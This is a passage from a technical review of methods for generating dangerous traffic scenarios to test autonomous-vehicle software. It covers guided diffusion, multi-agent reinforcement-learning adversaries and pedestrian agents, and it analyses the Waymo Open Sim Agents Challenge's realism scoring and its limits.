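In *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025), guidance raised the number of collisions but slightly reduced how often vehicles left the road, because it also included terms for realistic driving. SafeSim's guidance similarly combines several terms. It rewards a collision with the ego vehicle, controls the relative speed and time-to-collision, prevents crashes among the other road users and keeps the adversary on its route, according to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous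 Driving Systems* (2025). These are largely STRIVE's penalties, but SafeSim applies them while the model removes noise.

### Where the dangerous behaviour comes from

A formula that rewards closeness may produce crashes unlike those that people cause. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, criticise such hand-written formulas and learn from accident records instead. They train an autoencoder only on risky situations, each described by the relative position, heading and speed of the ego vehicle and one other vehicle. In simulation, the other vehicles drive normally until the program detects a risk. The program then adjusts the model of normal driving so that the next movements resemble those in the accident data.

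*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) applies a similar idea to a diffusion model. The program matches the current scene to a real crash and aligns the crash path with a candidate adversary's position. In the last few steps of noise removal, guidance pulls the adversary towards that path, including the order and timing of its moves. The adversary's behaviour is therefore based on what a person did in a real crash, but that crash involved a different driver in the ego vehicle's place, and the ego vehicle may respond differently.

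Language models can also help specify which scene to generate. In *LD-Scene* (2025), a tester describes a dangerous situation in words, and a language model turns the description into code for the guidance formula. *AnchorDrive* (2026) first uses a language model to simulate the scene, then uses diffusion to make the resulting paths more realistic. Both make it easier to request a particular scene, but a tester still has to check whether the scene is plausible and the collision avoidable.

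### Who is controlled and who can react

Generating everyone's movements jointly is different from making several road users dangerous together.

| Method | Movements from the learned model | Pushed towards danger | Pedestrians | Others react to the ego vehicle during a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | All other vehicles | Mainly the likeliest adversary | Only in a small demonstration | No |
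| Pal and colleagues | One adversary | The same vehicle | Replay recordings | Vehicles only |
| Phoolari and colleagues | Up to 64 road users | A chosen set, with one attacker in the published example | No separate results | Yes |

Pedestrians replayed from recordings can make a test unfair, because they cross when it was safe to cross in front of the recorded car. If the adversary's cut-in delays the ego vehicle by 2 seconds, a pedestrian may step out directly in front of it. The planner then faces two dangers at once, but only because the pedestrian cannot react to the delay.

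## Several adversaries that learn to act together

Two road users who each behave plausibly can also cause a collision that neither would cause alone. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving along a one-way street with a car beside it in the left lane, and a pedestrian steps off the right-hand kerb too close for the ego vehicle to stop in time. The ego vehicle could avoid the pedestrian by swerving into the left lane if the car weren't there, and it would have no reason to swerve if the pedestrian had stayed on the kerb.

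Suppose an adversarial car and a pedestrian each choose one of ten actions, and only one of the 100 possible pairs causes a collision with the vehicle under test. A search that keeps the car on a wrong action and tries all ten pedestrian actions gets ten safe runs, so the results don't show that stepping out is one of the two actions needed. Keeping the pedestrian on a wrong action and varying the car's has the same problem. Choosing both actions at random has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the right pair, and with *k* road users the chance is 1 in 10^*k*.

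Adaptive stress testing had trouble with two pedestrians because a single seed moved both. Here, even controlling each road user separately gives the search no guidance. A criticality measure helps a little because the gap between the ego vehicle and the pedestrian shrinks when the pedestrian steps out, even if the ego vehicle then swerves. But the measure does not reward the car, which contributes only by being in the way. STRIVE's gradient-based search also depends on a score that improves before the collision.

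### A moving target for every learner

Multi-agent reinforcement learning gives each adversary its own policy and trains them all in the same runs. If each adversary in the example receives 1 point for a collision, then while the pedestrian still acts at random, the car averages 0.1 points for blocking the lane and 0 for each of its other nine actions. The car can learn from that difference. With four adversaries, the right action leads to a collision in only 1 of 1,000 runs on average, because the other three must also happen to choose correctly.

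The car's reward also depends on what the pedestrian has learned so far. If the pedestrian comes to step out in only 1% of runs, the value of blocking falls to 0.01. If the pedestrian learns to step out in half of them, it rises to 0.5. The car's earlier experience is then out of date, although neither the street nor the driving stack has changed.

A common remedy is a centralised critic, a network that takes everyone's observations and actions as input during training and estimates how good each combination is. In this one-step example, the critic assigns 1 to the pair in which one adversary blocks and the other steps out, and 0 to every other pair, regardless of how often each adversary chooses those actions. Each policy acts only on what its own road user observes, so the critic can be dropped after training. In longer runs, the critic's estimates still change as the policies change, because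 they depend on what everyone does next.

The other difficulty is credit assignment, or working out whose actions caused the result. If a cyclist 50 metres behind also earns a point for the collision, it learns to repeat whatever it was doing. One solution, the difference reward, gives each road user the result with it present minus the result with it absent. Removing either the car or the pedestrian would prevent the collision, so each gets 1 − 0 = 1, while the cyclist gets 1 − 1 = 0. But if two cars block the lane and either alone would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so both get 0.

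### How Wachi divides the reward

Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained adversaries to make a rule-based driver fail. Whenever the driver fails, the program looks for the adversaries responsible:

1. It repeats the run with each adversary alone. Any that still makes the driver fail is a class 1 contributor.
2. It repeats the run with each pair of the remaining adversaries. If a pair makes the driver fail, both are class 2 contributors.
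3. It continues with larger groups, up to a limit that the tester sets.

The car and the pedestrian would both be class 2, and the cyclist would be in no class. Two cars that could each cause the failure alone would both be class 1, so this method avoids the problem with the difference reward.

With three adversaries, it takes at most six extra runs to identify whether a single adversary or a pair caused a failure. With 30 adversaries and groups of up to three, the maximum rises to 4,525. Wachi argues that a low limit on group size is usually enough because accidents involve only a few cars. The test with three adversaries checked only single adversaries and pairs, so a failure that needed all three would have had no identified contributor and earned no adversarial reward. The extra runs can also give misleading results, because the remaining road users may drive differently when one of them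 is missing.

The program then divides the reward according to distance. An adversary at distance *d* from the driver has the contribution

g = exp(−βd),

where β sets how quickly the contribution fades. The biggest contributor receives 1 point, spread over the time steps in proportion to its *g*. The others receive points on the same scale, reduced by 10% for class 2.

Suppose β is 2 and the pedestrian's distance is 1, 0.5 and 0 in three successive steps. The contributions are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which give rewards of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A blocking car that stays at distance 0.5 throughout earns 0.66 in total. At distance 1 it earns only 0.24, even if its position is just as essential. Like the penalties in STRIVE, this formula undervalues a vehicle that closes an escape route from further away. Wachi suggests time-to-collision as an alternative to distance, but that would also give little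 reward to a car driving alongside at a constant gap.

### Restraint without traffic rules

Adversaries that earn points only for failures simply ram the driver. Wachi restrains them with a second reward:

total reward = personal reward + α × adversarial reward.

The adversaries earn the personal reward for making progress on their own journeys. In the simpler of two test worlds, they lose some of it if they reach their goal late or hit something. In the other, they earn it by keeping to the centre of the road and driving fast. This discourages self-destructive attacks, but it does not enforce traffic rules. An adversary that takes someone's right of way without losing time or hitting anything is not penalised.

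Failures are rare early in training, so the program stores runs with and without a failure in separate memories. After 2,500 runs in the simple world, it drew three quarters of its training examples from the runs with a failure.

The simple world was a flat area in which the driver headed straight for a goal and kept its distance from anyone who came close. The other test used a two-lane, one-way coastal road in AirSim, a 3D simulator from Microsoft. There the driver followed a recorded path, again keeping its distance from others, and failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 runs in which the driver failed.

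| Training of the adversaries | Simple world, 1 adversary | Simple world, 3 adversaries | AirSim, 1 adversary | AirSim, 2 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 2.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.9 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Both rewards | 8.6 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Both, divided by distance | 60.8 | 74.3 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| Both, divided among identified contributors | 79.6 | 82.9 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
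| Full method with separate memories | 95.6 | 99.2 | 78.1 | 84.5 |

Adversaries without a personal reward themselves failed in at least 98% of runs. With the full method, each adversary failed in no more than 3.4% of runs. In one AirSim run, an adversary made the driver hit a rock without itself touching the driver or any obstacle. A search that rewards only direct contact would have missed this collision.

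The results give less information about joint failures. If two AirSim adversaries had each independently made the driver fail 78.1% of the time, the driver would have failed in 95% of runs, but it failed in 84.5%. The second adversary may have added little more than another chance of the same kind of failure. The program sorts contributors into classes, so it could have counted the failures that needed two adversaries, but Wachi does not report those counts.

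With only one adversary, identifying the contributor should change nothing, yet the failure rate rose from 60.8% to 79.6% in the simple world and from 42.3% to 65.6% in AirSim. Differences between training runs may explain the rise. If so, the smaller gain with three adversaries, from 74.3% to 82.9%, is weak evidence that identifying contributors helps.

### Pedestrians who agree on who crosses

Road users can also coordinate without learning. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, a study led from the University of Bristol, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2020) programmed groups of 1 to 20 pedestrians. Each pedestrian was a software agent with goals and its own view of the situation. The test world, divided into cells 1.5 metres wide, was a straight road 99 metres long with two lanes and a pavement on each side. A vehicle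 drove along one lane at 9 metres per second, and the pedestrians walked at 1.4 metres per second.

A test counted as successful if a pedestrian entered a 9-metre zone that began 12 metres ahead of the vehicle. Anyone closer would have been inside its stopping distance, so the vehicle could not have avoided a collision. The table shows the results for three pedestrians, with 1,000 runs for each behaviour.

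| Behaviour | Successful tests | Computing time for the pedestrians | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 42.7% | 0.09 s | 23 |
| Walk along the pavement, cross at a random moment | 56.0% | 0.08 s | 82 |
| Cross when the vehicle is near | 85.5% | 0.37 s | 86 |
| Choose the pedestrian nearest the vehicle to cross | 71.7% | 0.49 s | 235 |

A single pedestrian that reacted to the vehicle succeeded more than twice as often as one that moved randomly. With ten or more pedestrians, the difference largely disappeared, because the road was so full that somebody was usually in the zone even with random movement.

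Tests succeeded less often when the pedestrians coordinated, because they chose only one pedestrian to attempt a crossing. When each reacted separately, several could try. Chance and colleagues consider the single crossing more realistic, but their score for natural behaviour, which penalises time spent in the road, did not differ significantly between the two methods. Franco-Vivo's voting pedestrians, described earlier, follow a similar rule, and neither rule is designed to find dangers that require two pedestrians.

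Pedestrians who moved at random needed about 0.2 seconds of computing time per successful test, including time spent on failed tests, compared with 0.4 for those who crossed when the vehicle was near. These times exclude the driving stack. If each test took 57 seconds, as scenoRITA needed for a scenario, random movement would take 133 seconds per successful test and reacting to the vehicle would take 67.

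The Bristol study used no driving stack. The vehicle never braked or turned, so the percentages measure how often the pedestrians created a fair challenge. A driving stack that slowed down early would change the timing of every crossing.

### Twelve pedestrians who learn with the vehicle

Pedestrians can also learn in the same training runs as the vehicle. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained 12 pedestrians together with one vehicle. The pedestrians lose points for collisions, so they are not adversaries. They follow fixed routes, and their shared policy controls only whether they go or wait.

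Each pedestrian has a hidden tendency to jaywalk, a random number between 0 and 1. When the policy chooses to go, the chance of jaywalking is a quarter of that number. The vehicle cannot observe this tendency, but the centralised critic can during training. The simulator is so simple that 655 million steps took about 20 minutes on one graphics card. At the speed of the DriveSim test, the same number of steps would take about 180 years.

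Aryan and colleagues tested each of two vehicles with two kinds of pedestrian in the same 500 situations. The scripted pedestrians never wait. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision.

| Vehicle | With scripted pedestrians | With learned pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with scripted pedestrians | 20% | 16% |
| Trained with learned pedestrians | 16% | 14% |

The paper's main result is that training together cut the collision rate by 30%, from 20% to 14%, but this comparison changes both the vehicle and the pedestrians. Changing either one alone gives 16%, which is not clearly different from 20% or 14% because each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points. Aryan and colleagues call the pedestrians' waiting emergent, but the reward includes a bonus for waiting near a fast vehicle.

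Jaywalkers made up 13% of crossings but were involved in 62% of collisions. The vehicle travelled at 8.1 metres per second when within 3 metres of jaywalkers and 5.4 when within 3 metres of people on crosswalks, which suggests that it did not anticipate the jaywalkers. The 62% is a poor measure of how many collisions jaywalking causes, because turning jaywalking off reduced the collision rate only from 16% to 15%. If jaywalking had caused 62% of collisions and nothing else had changed, the rate would have fallen to about 6%.

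Pedestrians who learn to avoid collisions have the same drawback for testing as the careful COMMOTIONS pedestrians, because they can keep out of the way of a bad driver. They are useful as ordinary traffic around a separate adversary if they wait much as real people do.

### Adjusting or freezing the adversary

Adversaries that get better at causing crashes may soon become too hard for the software under test. In *Generating Test Cases for Autonomous Vehicles With Controllable Levels of Difficulty*, Wang, Ma and Lai (2026) control the difficulty with one number. They use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The ego vehicle announces a lane change, and a car behind it in the target lane responds with the acceleration that most obstructs the ego vehicle without causing a collision.

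The number α runs from 0 to 50. In one version it makes the rear car value obstruction more and smooth driving less:

blocking reward = (1 − α/50) × comfort + (α/50) × obstruction.

In the other version, the rear car starts to obstruct once the gap is smaller than a base distance plus α metres. Both versions were run 100 times at each of 11 levels of α. As α increased, the ego vehicle completed fewer lane changes, and those it completed took longer. It never collided in the failed runs, but waited for a safe gap until time ran out. The test therefore showed that α controls how hard the task is, but not whether a higher setting exposes more dangerous faults.

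The second version may work for a different reason than the one given. The rear car always started 10 metres behind the ego vehicle, and the suggested base distance is 20 metres, so the car was already close enough to obstruct at every setting. The effect probably came from another term, which penalises differences in speed more heavily as α rises. Wang and colleagues tested only one adversary and leave multiple adversaries to future work.

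*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the adversaries and the ego vehicle in turns. A language model converts a written description into a traffic scene, and reinforcement learning trains the adversaries in it. The program then freezes the adversaries and trains the ego vehicle to avoid them. Runs in which the ego vehicle succeeds go into a library for later scenes. Freezing makes learning more stable because the adversaries don't change while the ego vehicle trains, but the ego vehicle can learn to avoid these particular adversaries without becoming a safer driver in general.

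### How many acted at once, and against whom

Adversaries that train against one driver may learn only that driver's weaknesses. A tester has to run them against other driving software to find out whether their behaviour is dangerous more generally.

| Study | Road users controlled at once | Ego vehicle | Unseen driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachi | 1 to 3 adversaries | Fixed rules | No |
| Chance and colleagues | 1 to 20 programmed pedestrians | Constant speed, no reactions | No driver at all |
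| Aryan and colleagues | 12 cooperative pedestrians | Small neural network | Yes, one |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 adversary | The study's own lane-changing model | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | One or more adversaries | Network trained against them | No |

The only unseen driver was the vehicle that Aryan and colleagues had trained with scripted pedestrians, and it is far simpler than a full driving stack. These studies therefore provide no evidence that several trained adversaries would find joint failures in software such as Apollo or Autoware.

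Other researchers have trained groups of vehicles. Nahorna (2024), in *Adversarial Black-Box Testing of Self-Driving Vehicle Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning*, compares methods for training one or several attackers on motorways, merges and other roads. The attackers have no access to the target's algorithm, but the target is a simple simulated vehicle. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolving Scenario Generation Method based on Dual-modal Driver Model*, argue that cooperation between the surrounding vehicles makes generating critical scenarios more efficient. *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking* (2025) requires the attacking vehicles to follow safety rules while they disrupt the ego vehicle. This restrains them more directly than Wachi's personal reward does.

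### The objection that real road users do not cooperate

*Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* criticises two earlier tools, DeepCollision and MORLOT, for using one program to control all the other road users. Real drivers and pedestrians act independently and rarely plan a crash together. The paper proposes training the car in front as an independent adversary instead.

A central program that controls all the adversaries can move a car into the left lane using information that the pedestrian is about to step out, which no real driver would have. Giving each adversary its own policy only partly solves this, because joint training can still teach the car to pull alongside the vehicle under test in places where the pedestrian tends to step out.

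Road users acting independently can produce the same movements as coordinated adversaries by chance. Suppose a car is alongside the autonomous vehicle in 20% of encounters and a pedestrian steps out dangerously in one of 10,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in 50,000 encounters, which a large fleet would meet often, and the car's driver has made no mistake. If the collision instead needed two independent errors, each with a probability of one in 10,000, it would happen once in 100 million encounters. With four such errors, the figure is one in 10¹⁶, which a developer could reasonably ignore.

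What matters for a tester is therefore how often ordinary people would produce the same movements, whether or not the adversaries learned them together. For a complete run, that probability is

p(start) × the product of p(aᵢₜ | oᵢₜ) over all road users *i* and time steps *t*,

where *aᵢₜ* is what a road user does and *oᵢₜ* is what that road user can observe or remember at that moment. The formula lets people react to each other, but not to intentions they can't see. As in adaptive stress testing, a search could subtract points for each unlikely action. It would then involve a second road user only if that made a collision possible or more likely. Wachi's personal reward can't do this, because a loss of points for arriving late does not indicate how often people drive that way.

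Liu and colleagues take an intermediate approach in the method behind their track tests. A language model first proposes one adversary whose behaviour is plausible and challenging, and the surrounding traffic then increases the threat. This gives the first danger a believable cause, but a tester would still need to know how likely the adversary and the traffic are to behave this way together.

Errors also coincide more often than their separate frequencies suggest when they have a common cause. Suppose a siren sounds in 1% of encounters and raises a driver's and a pedestrian's individual chances of an error from one in 10,000 to one in 10. Across all encounters, each makes an error about once in 900. Multiplying those two rates gives a joint error once in about 830,000 encounters, but the true rate is one in 10,000, because nearly all the joint errors happen during a siren. A tester who leaves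 the siren out of what the road users can hear would underestimate the joint error rate by a factor of about 80.

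## Do simulated crowds behave like real ones? The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

To estimate how often several people would make the same dangerous moves by chance, a tester needs a model of how everyone in a scene moves together. Waymo, the driverless-car company, has publicly compared such models since 2023. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the task and scoring. Waymo has announced no formal contest for 2026 on its *Challenges* page, but researchers can still submit models to the leaderboards.

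### One second of recorded traffic, continued 32 times

Each test starts with a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic. The model must then move every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian for another 8 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. It must produce 32 different futures for each scene, which can contain up to 128 road users, including the ego vehicle. The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has about 487,000 scenes for training and 44,920 for testing. Waymo withholds the real continuations of the test scenes.

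The rules require a closed loop, so the model has to use every road user's current position to compute each step. They also require one part of the model to control the ego vehicle and a separate part to control all other road users. In principle, a developer could then replace the part that controls the ego vehicle with a new version of a driving stack.

Montali and colleagues explain why simpler alternatives are inadequate. Road users who replay recorded movements seem far too aggressive because they never give way when the ego vehicle does something new, while those who follow formulas such as the Intelligent Driver Model are too accommodating.

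### How 32 futures become one score

A model scores well if what really happened is a likely outcome according to its 32 futures. For a feature such as speed, the scoring program pools a road user's values from all the futures, which gives 32 × 80 = 2,560 speeds, and calculates what share falls into each of several ranges. It then looks up the share for the recorded speed at each time step and averages the logarithms:

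score = exp(average over all time steps of log(share of the range that contains the recorded value)).

Suppose a simulated cyclist rides at 0 to 2 metres per second for 20% of the time, at 2 to 4 for 50% and at 4 to 6 for 30%. The real cyclist rode at 3 metres per second for 4 seconds and at 5 for another 4 seconds. The score is √(0.5 × 0.3) = 0.39. If all 32 simulated futures were exact copies of the recording, the 2 to 4 and 4 to 6 ranges would each have a 50% share, and the score would be √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. This is the highest possible score for this cyclist, which is why even recorded traffic scores less than 1.

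For collisions, each future records only whether each road user collided. If the cyclist collides in two of the 32 futures and the real cyclist did not collide, the score before adjustment is 30/32. The program adds 0.1 to the count for each outcome, so that an outcome missing from all 32 futures does not get a probability of zero. The adjusted score is 30.1/32.2 = 0.93.

The final score is a weighted average over ten features. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) list the 2025 weights and the results for their own model, SMART-R1, in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*.

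| Feature | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.387 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.408 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.522 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.661 |
| Distance to the nearest object | 0.10 | 0.392 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.971 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.10 | 0.830 |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 | 0.682 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.955 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.982 |

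Multiplying each result by its weight and adding the products gives 0.786. Collisions and leaving the road together make up half the total weight. In 2023, each of these two counted only twice as much as any other feature, and no feature covered red lights, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

### How the leading models move everyone together

Language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and SMART-R1 does the same with movements. Its vocabulary consists of short template movements. At each step, for each road user, a neural network uses the map, that road user's past and the other road users to give every template a probability. The program then draws one template per road user, moves everyone and repeats.

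The draws within a step are independent, so two simulated drivers who reach a junction together may both set off. Neither can respond to the other's decision until the next step. They coordinate by reacting to each other, without a joint plan.

Pei and colleagues train the model in stages. It first learns to predict the next recorded movement. It then generates complete futures, choosing at each step whichever of its most likely movements stays closest to the recording, so that it learns to recover from small errors. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which uses the challenge's own realism score as the reward. The movements in a run become more likely if the run scores above 0.77 and less likely if it scores below. A final round of imitation restores the recorded behaviour that the model has lost.

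On a 2% sample of the validation scenes, all this raised the score from 0.7725 to 0.7746. Some of that small gain may come from fitting the scoring formula rather than from better behaviour. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) and *RLFTSim* (2026) also fine-tune movement models with reinforcement learning. RLFTSim can add a reward for reaching a chosen destination, which gives a tester some control over where road users go.

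In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) compare several models on the 2025 version of the score. Their own model, CNeVA, uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion that also turns noise into movement.

| Model | How it generates movement | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Everyone keeps going as before | 0.3985 |
| SceneDiffuser | Diffusion | 0.7030 |
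| CNeVA | Flow matching, with four settings per road user | 0.7145 |
| Versatile Behavior Diffusion | Diffusion | 0.7200 |
| TrajTok | Next movement from a vocabulary | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | Next movement from a vocabulary | 0.7855 |
| Recorded traffic | Copies of what really happened | 0.8330 |

On a scale from the score of a constant-velocity model (0%) to that of recorded traffic (100%), SMART-R1 reaches 89%. The 2023 winner reached 82% on that year's version of the challenge. Slightly under half of the remaining gap comes from the interaction features (collisions, time-to-collision and distance to the nearest object). Pei and colleagues list eight leading models with scores between 0.7814 and 0.7858. That range is a tenth of the gap between the best of them and recorded traffic.

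Models that a tester can adjust score lower. CNeVA has settings for how much each road user avoids danger, stays on the road, drives slowly and accelerates gently. It reached 0.7145 only with a step that selects the best of 128 candidates. Lu and colleagues found that a setting can appear to work for the wrong reason. In an early version, the setting for slower driving had a strong effect because 76% of the road users nearly stopped. In the final version, road users with this setting kept 95% of their recorded speed.

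### Why a good score says little about rare behaviour

Suppose drivers overlook the cyclist and turn into their path in one in a million encounters with cyclists. Waymo scores 44,520 of the test scenes. If each contained one encounter, the chance that any of them included this mistake would be only about 4%. The true chance is even lower, because Waymo cut the scenes from longer recordings and many of them overlap.

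Even if the mistake did occur, a model that could never reproduce it would lose at most 0.00002 from its average score, because the mistake would affect only one scene in 44,520. A model that had the frequency exactly right would rarely do better, because its 32 futures for that scene would have only a 32 in a million chance of including the mistake.

The score is almost as insensitive to behaviour that is far too common in the simulation. Suppose one road user in a million really collides within 8 seconds, but one in 1,000 does so in the simulation. Each road user has 32 simulated futures, so the average number containing a collision is 0.032, which lowers the collision result by about 0.001 and the total by 0.00025. This is less than the difference between the top two models in the table, yet a crash rate estimated with this traffic could be a thousand times too high. As with the bell curves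 that produced no motorway crashes, a good match to ordinary driving is little evidence that the simulation gets the rate of rare events right.

The leading models collide too often. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, measured a collision rate of 5.5% for SMART, the model on which SMART-R1 builds, and 4.7% for CAT-K, a fine-tuned version. Some of these collisions may be slight overlaps between the simplified shapes that represent road users, but the rate in 8 seconds of real traffic is far lower.

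A model can collide less and still get a lower realism score. When Wang and colleagues used safety and traffic rules to guide CAT-K's choices, its collision rate fell to 4.2%, but its realism score fell too, from 0.7647 to 0.7611. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART with simulated drivers that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best of the others, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its journeys.

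Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the recordings. If a car brakes for an obstacle that the recording vehicle can't see, the car appears in the data to stop for no reason, and a model may learn to stop for no reason. Their system, CRAFT, trains a second network to recognise abnormal behaviour in complete simulated scenes, then uses it to make such behaviour less likely while the simulation runs. This cut collisions by 31% and traffic violations by 33%, without retraining the traffic model.

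However, removing collisions does not necessarily make simulated traffic more realistic. Several teams in the 2023 challenge designed their models to avoid collisions, and Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove rare but real behaviour, such as distracted driving. They also note that the dataset has few examples of rare, dangerous driving. Scoring models against these recordings therefore mostly favours error-free road users, although testers need ones that make human mistakes at a realistic rate.

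### Pedestrians and groups

The models must simulate pedestrians, but Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, which sets out the current rules, lists no separate score for them. Time-to-collision and red-light violations count only for vehicles. If a tenth of the scored road users were pedestrians, a model that averaged 0.795 for the others and 0.70 for pedestrians would score 0.7855 overall, the same as SMART-R1 in the table.

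According to Wang and colleagues, the official score also covers only the road users that the benchmark selects. In 2023, one team moved all the others at constant velocity. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that every road user in a crowded scene behaves plausibly, so Wang and colleagues also measure collisions and violations among all moving road users.

Groups are harder to judge because the program compares most features separately for each person. Suppose ten friends at a kerb either all cross or all wait, with equal probability. One model reproduces this exactly, and another lets each friend decide by an independent coin toss. Each friend walks in half the futures under both models, so their speed results are the same. The distance to the nearest person may differ a little, but nothing else in the score would differ because the second model has split up the group. Yet the models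 test a driving stack very differently, since the road stays clear in half the runs with the first but, on average, in only one run in 1,024 with the second.

Pooling the time steps also hides the order of events. A pedestrian who waits for 4 seconds and then walks for 4 has the same mix of speeds as one who walks first and then stops. Montali and colleagues chose this method so that a model would not lose points for producing the right behaviour slightly early or late. But when someone crosses in front of a car, the timing may determine whether they collide. Researchers tested how well the human-like pedestrian models described earlier match when people choose to cross, but the challenge has no such test.

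### What Waymo discloses about its own tests

Waymo calls simulation a key ingredient in developing its vehicles. It says it needs simulated road users that react realistically, because replayed ones cannot react. Montali and colleagues, all Waymo employees, name safety validation as one of the most promising uses, by which they mean plain sampling with realistic road users.

These publications explain why Waymo wants such road users, but they don't name the model it uses in its safety tests, report how well that model reproduces dangerous mistakes, or compare its predicted crash rates with those on the road. Outsiders can measure a submitted model against Waymo's recordings, but they can't use the leaderboard to check the company's internal simulations.

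The challenge also never requires simulated road users to react to an unfamiliar driving stack, which is the main reason for simulating them in a safety test. Entrants control the ego vehicle as well as everyone else, and they score higher when it drives as it did in the recording. Montali and colleagues suggest testing the simulated road users with driving software that entrants have not seen.

The challenge also doesn't allow anyone to enter the scene after the simulation begins, so a pedestrian hidden from the recording vehicle behind a parked van can't step out later. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that driving software must be careful around such hidden areas, and they planned to allow new arrivals in a later version, but the current rules still exclude them.

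Waymo also can't fully enforce its own rules, because entrants upload finished movements and not their software, so in 2023 the organisers read each team's report to check that the simulation was a closed loop. Some entries planned several seconds at a time without responding to changes in the scene. Such a model can score well and still be of little use with a driving stack that behaves unexpectedly.

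### The cost of running a crowd and the cost of searching it

Simulating many reactive road users takes fairly little computing power. In *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 vehicles at a busy junction with traffic lights for 60 seconds in openPASS, an open-source simulator. Each vehicle ran its own copy of a driver model that combines a modified Intelligent Driver Model with rules for steering, lane changes and right of way. All 20 reached their destinations without a collision or traffic violation.

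Each copy used about 7.5 MB of memory, or 150 MB for all 20, and the simulation ran on a single processor core. With one vehicle, the 60-second scene took about 2 seconds to compute. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles, so 20 would take about 40 seconds at most. These figures exclude a driving stack and simulated sensors, which can use far more computing resources than the surrounding traffic.

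Learned models need more computation per step than rule-based ones, but they can still be fast enough to run in real time. The diffusion model for up to 64 road users described earlier needs 91 milliseconds for each plan. At ten plans per simulated second, a 60-second scene would take about 55 seconds. Rule-based traffic is still attractive when a tester needs very many vehicles. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives the rule-based simulator SUMO a realism score of 0.653 on the 2024 version of the challenge, below the best learned models. It lists SUMO's scale, efficiency and low computing requirements as advantages.

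With plain sampling, estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate to within roughly 10% takes 100 million runs whether the scene contains two road users or 20, although each run is slower with more road users. At 40 seconds each, the runs would take 127 years on one core or 46 days on 1,000.

If a tester tried five values for each of CNeVA's four settings on each of 20 road users, there would be 5⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁶, combinations to search. Doubling the number of road users to 40 would roughly double the time for each run but square the number of combinations.

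The same problem arises inside a single run if a program tries to choose the best combination of moves for all road users. With eight candidate moves for each of 20 road users, CRAFT would have to evaluate 8²⁰ combinations at every step, about a billion billion. Instead, it draws eight complete sets of moves, scores each road user's move within its set, and selects a move for each road user separately. Wang and colleagues argue that this is accurate enough because a step lasts at most half a second, so most serious errors depend on a road user's own move. But the moves selected for two road users may come from different sets, and CRAFT will not have checked those moves together.
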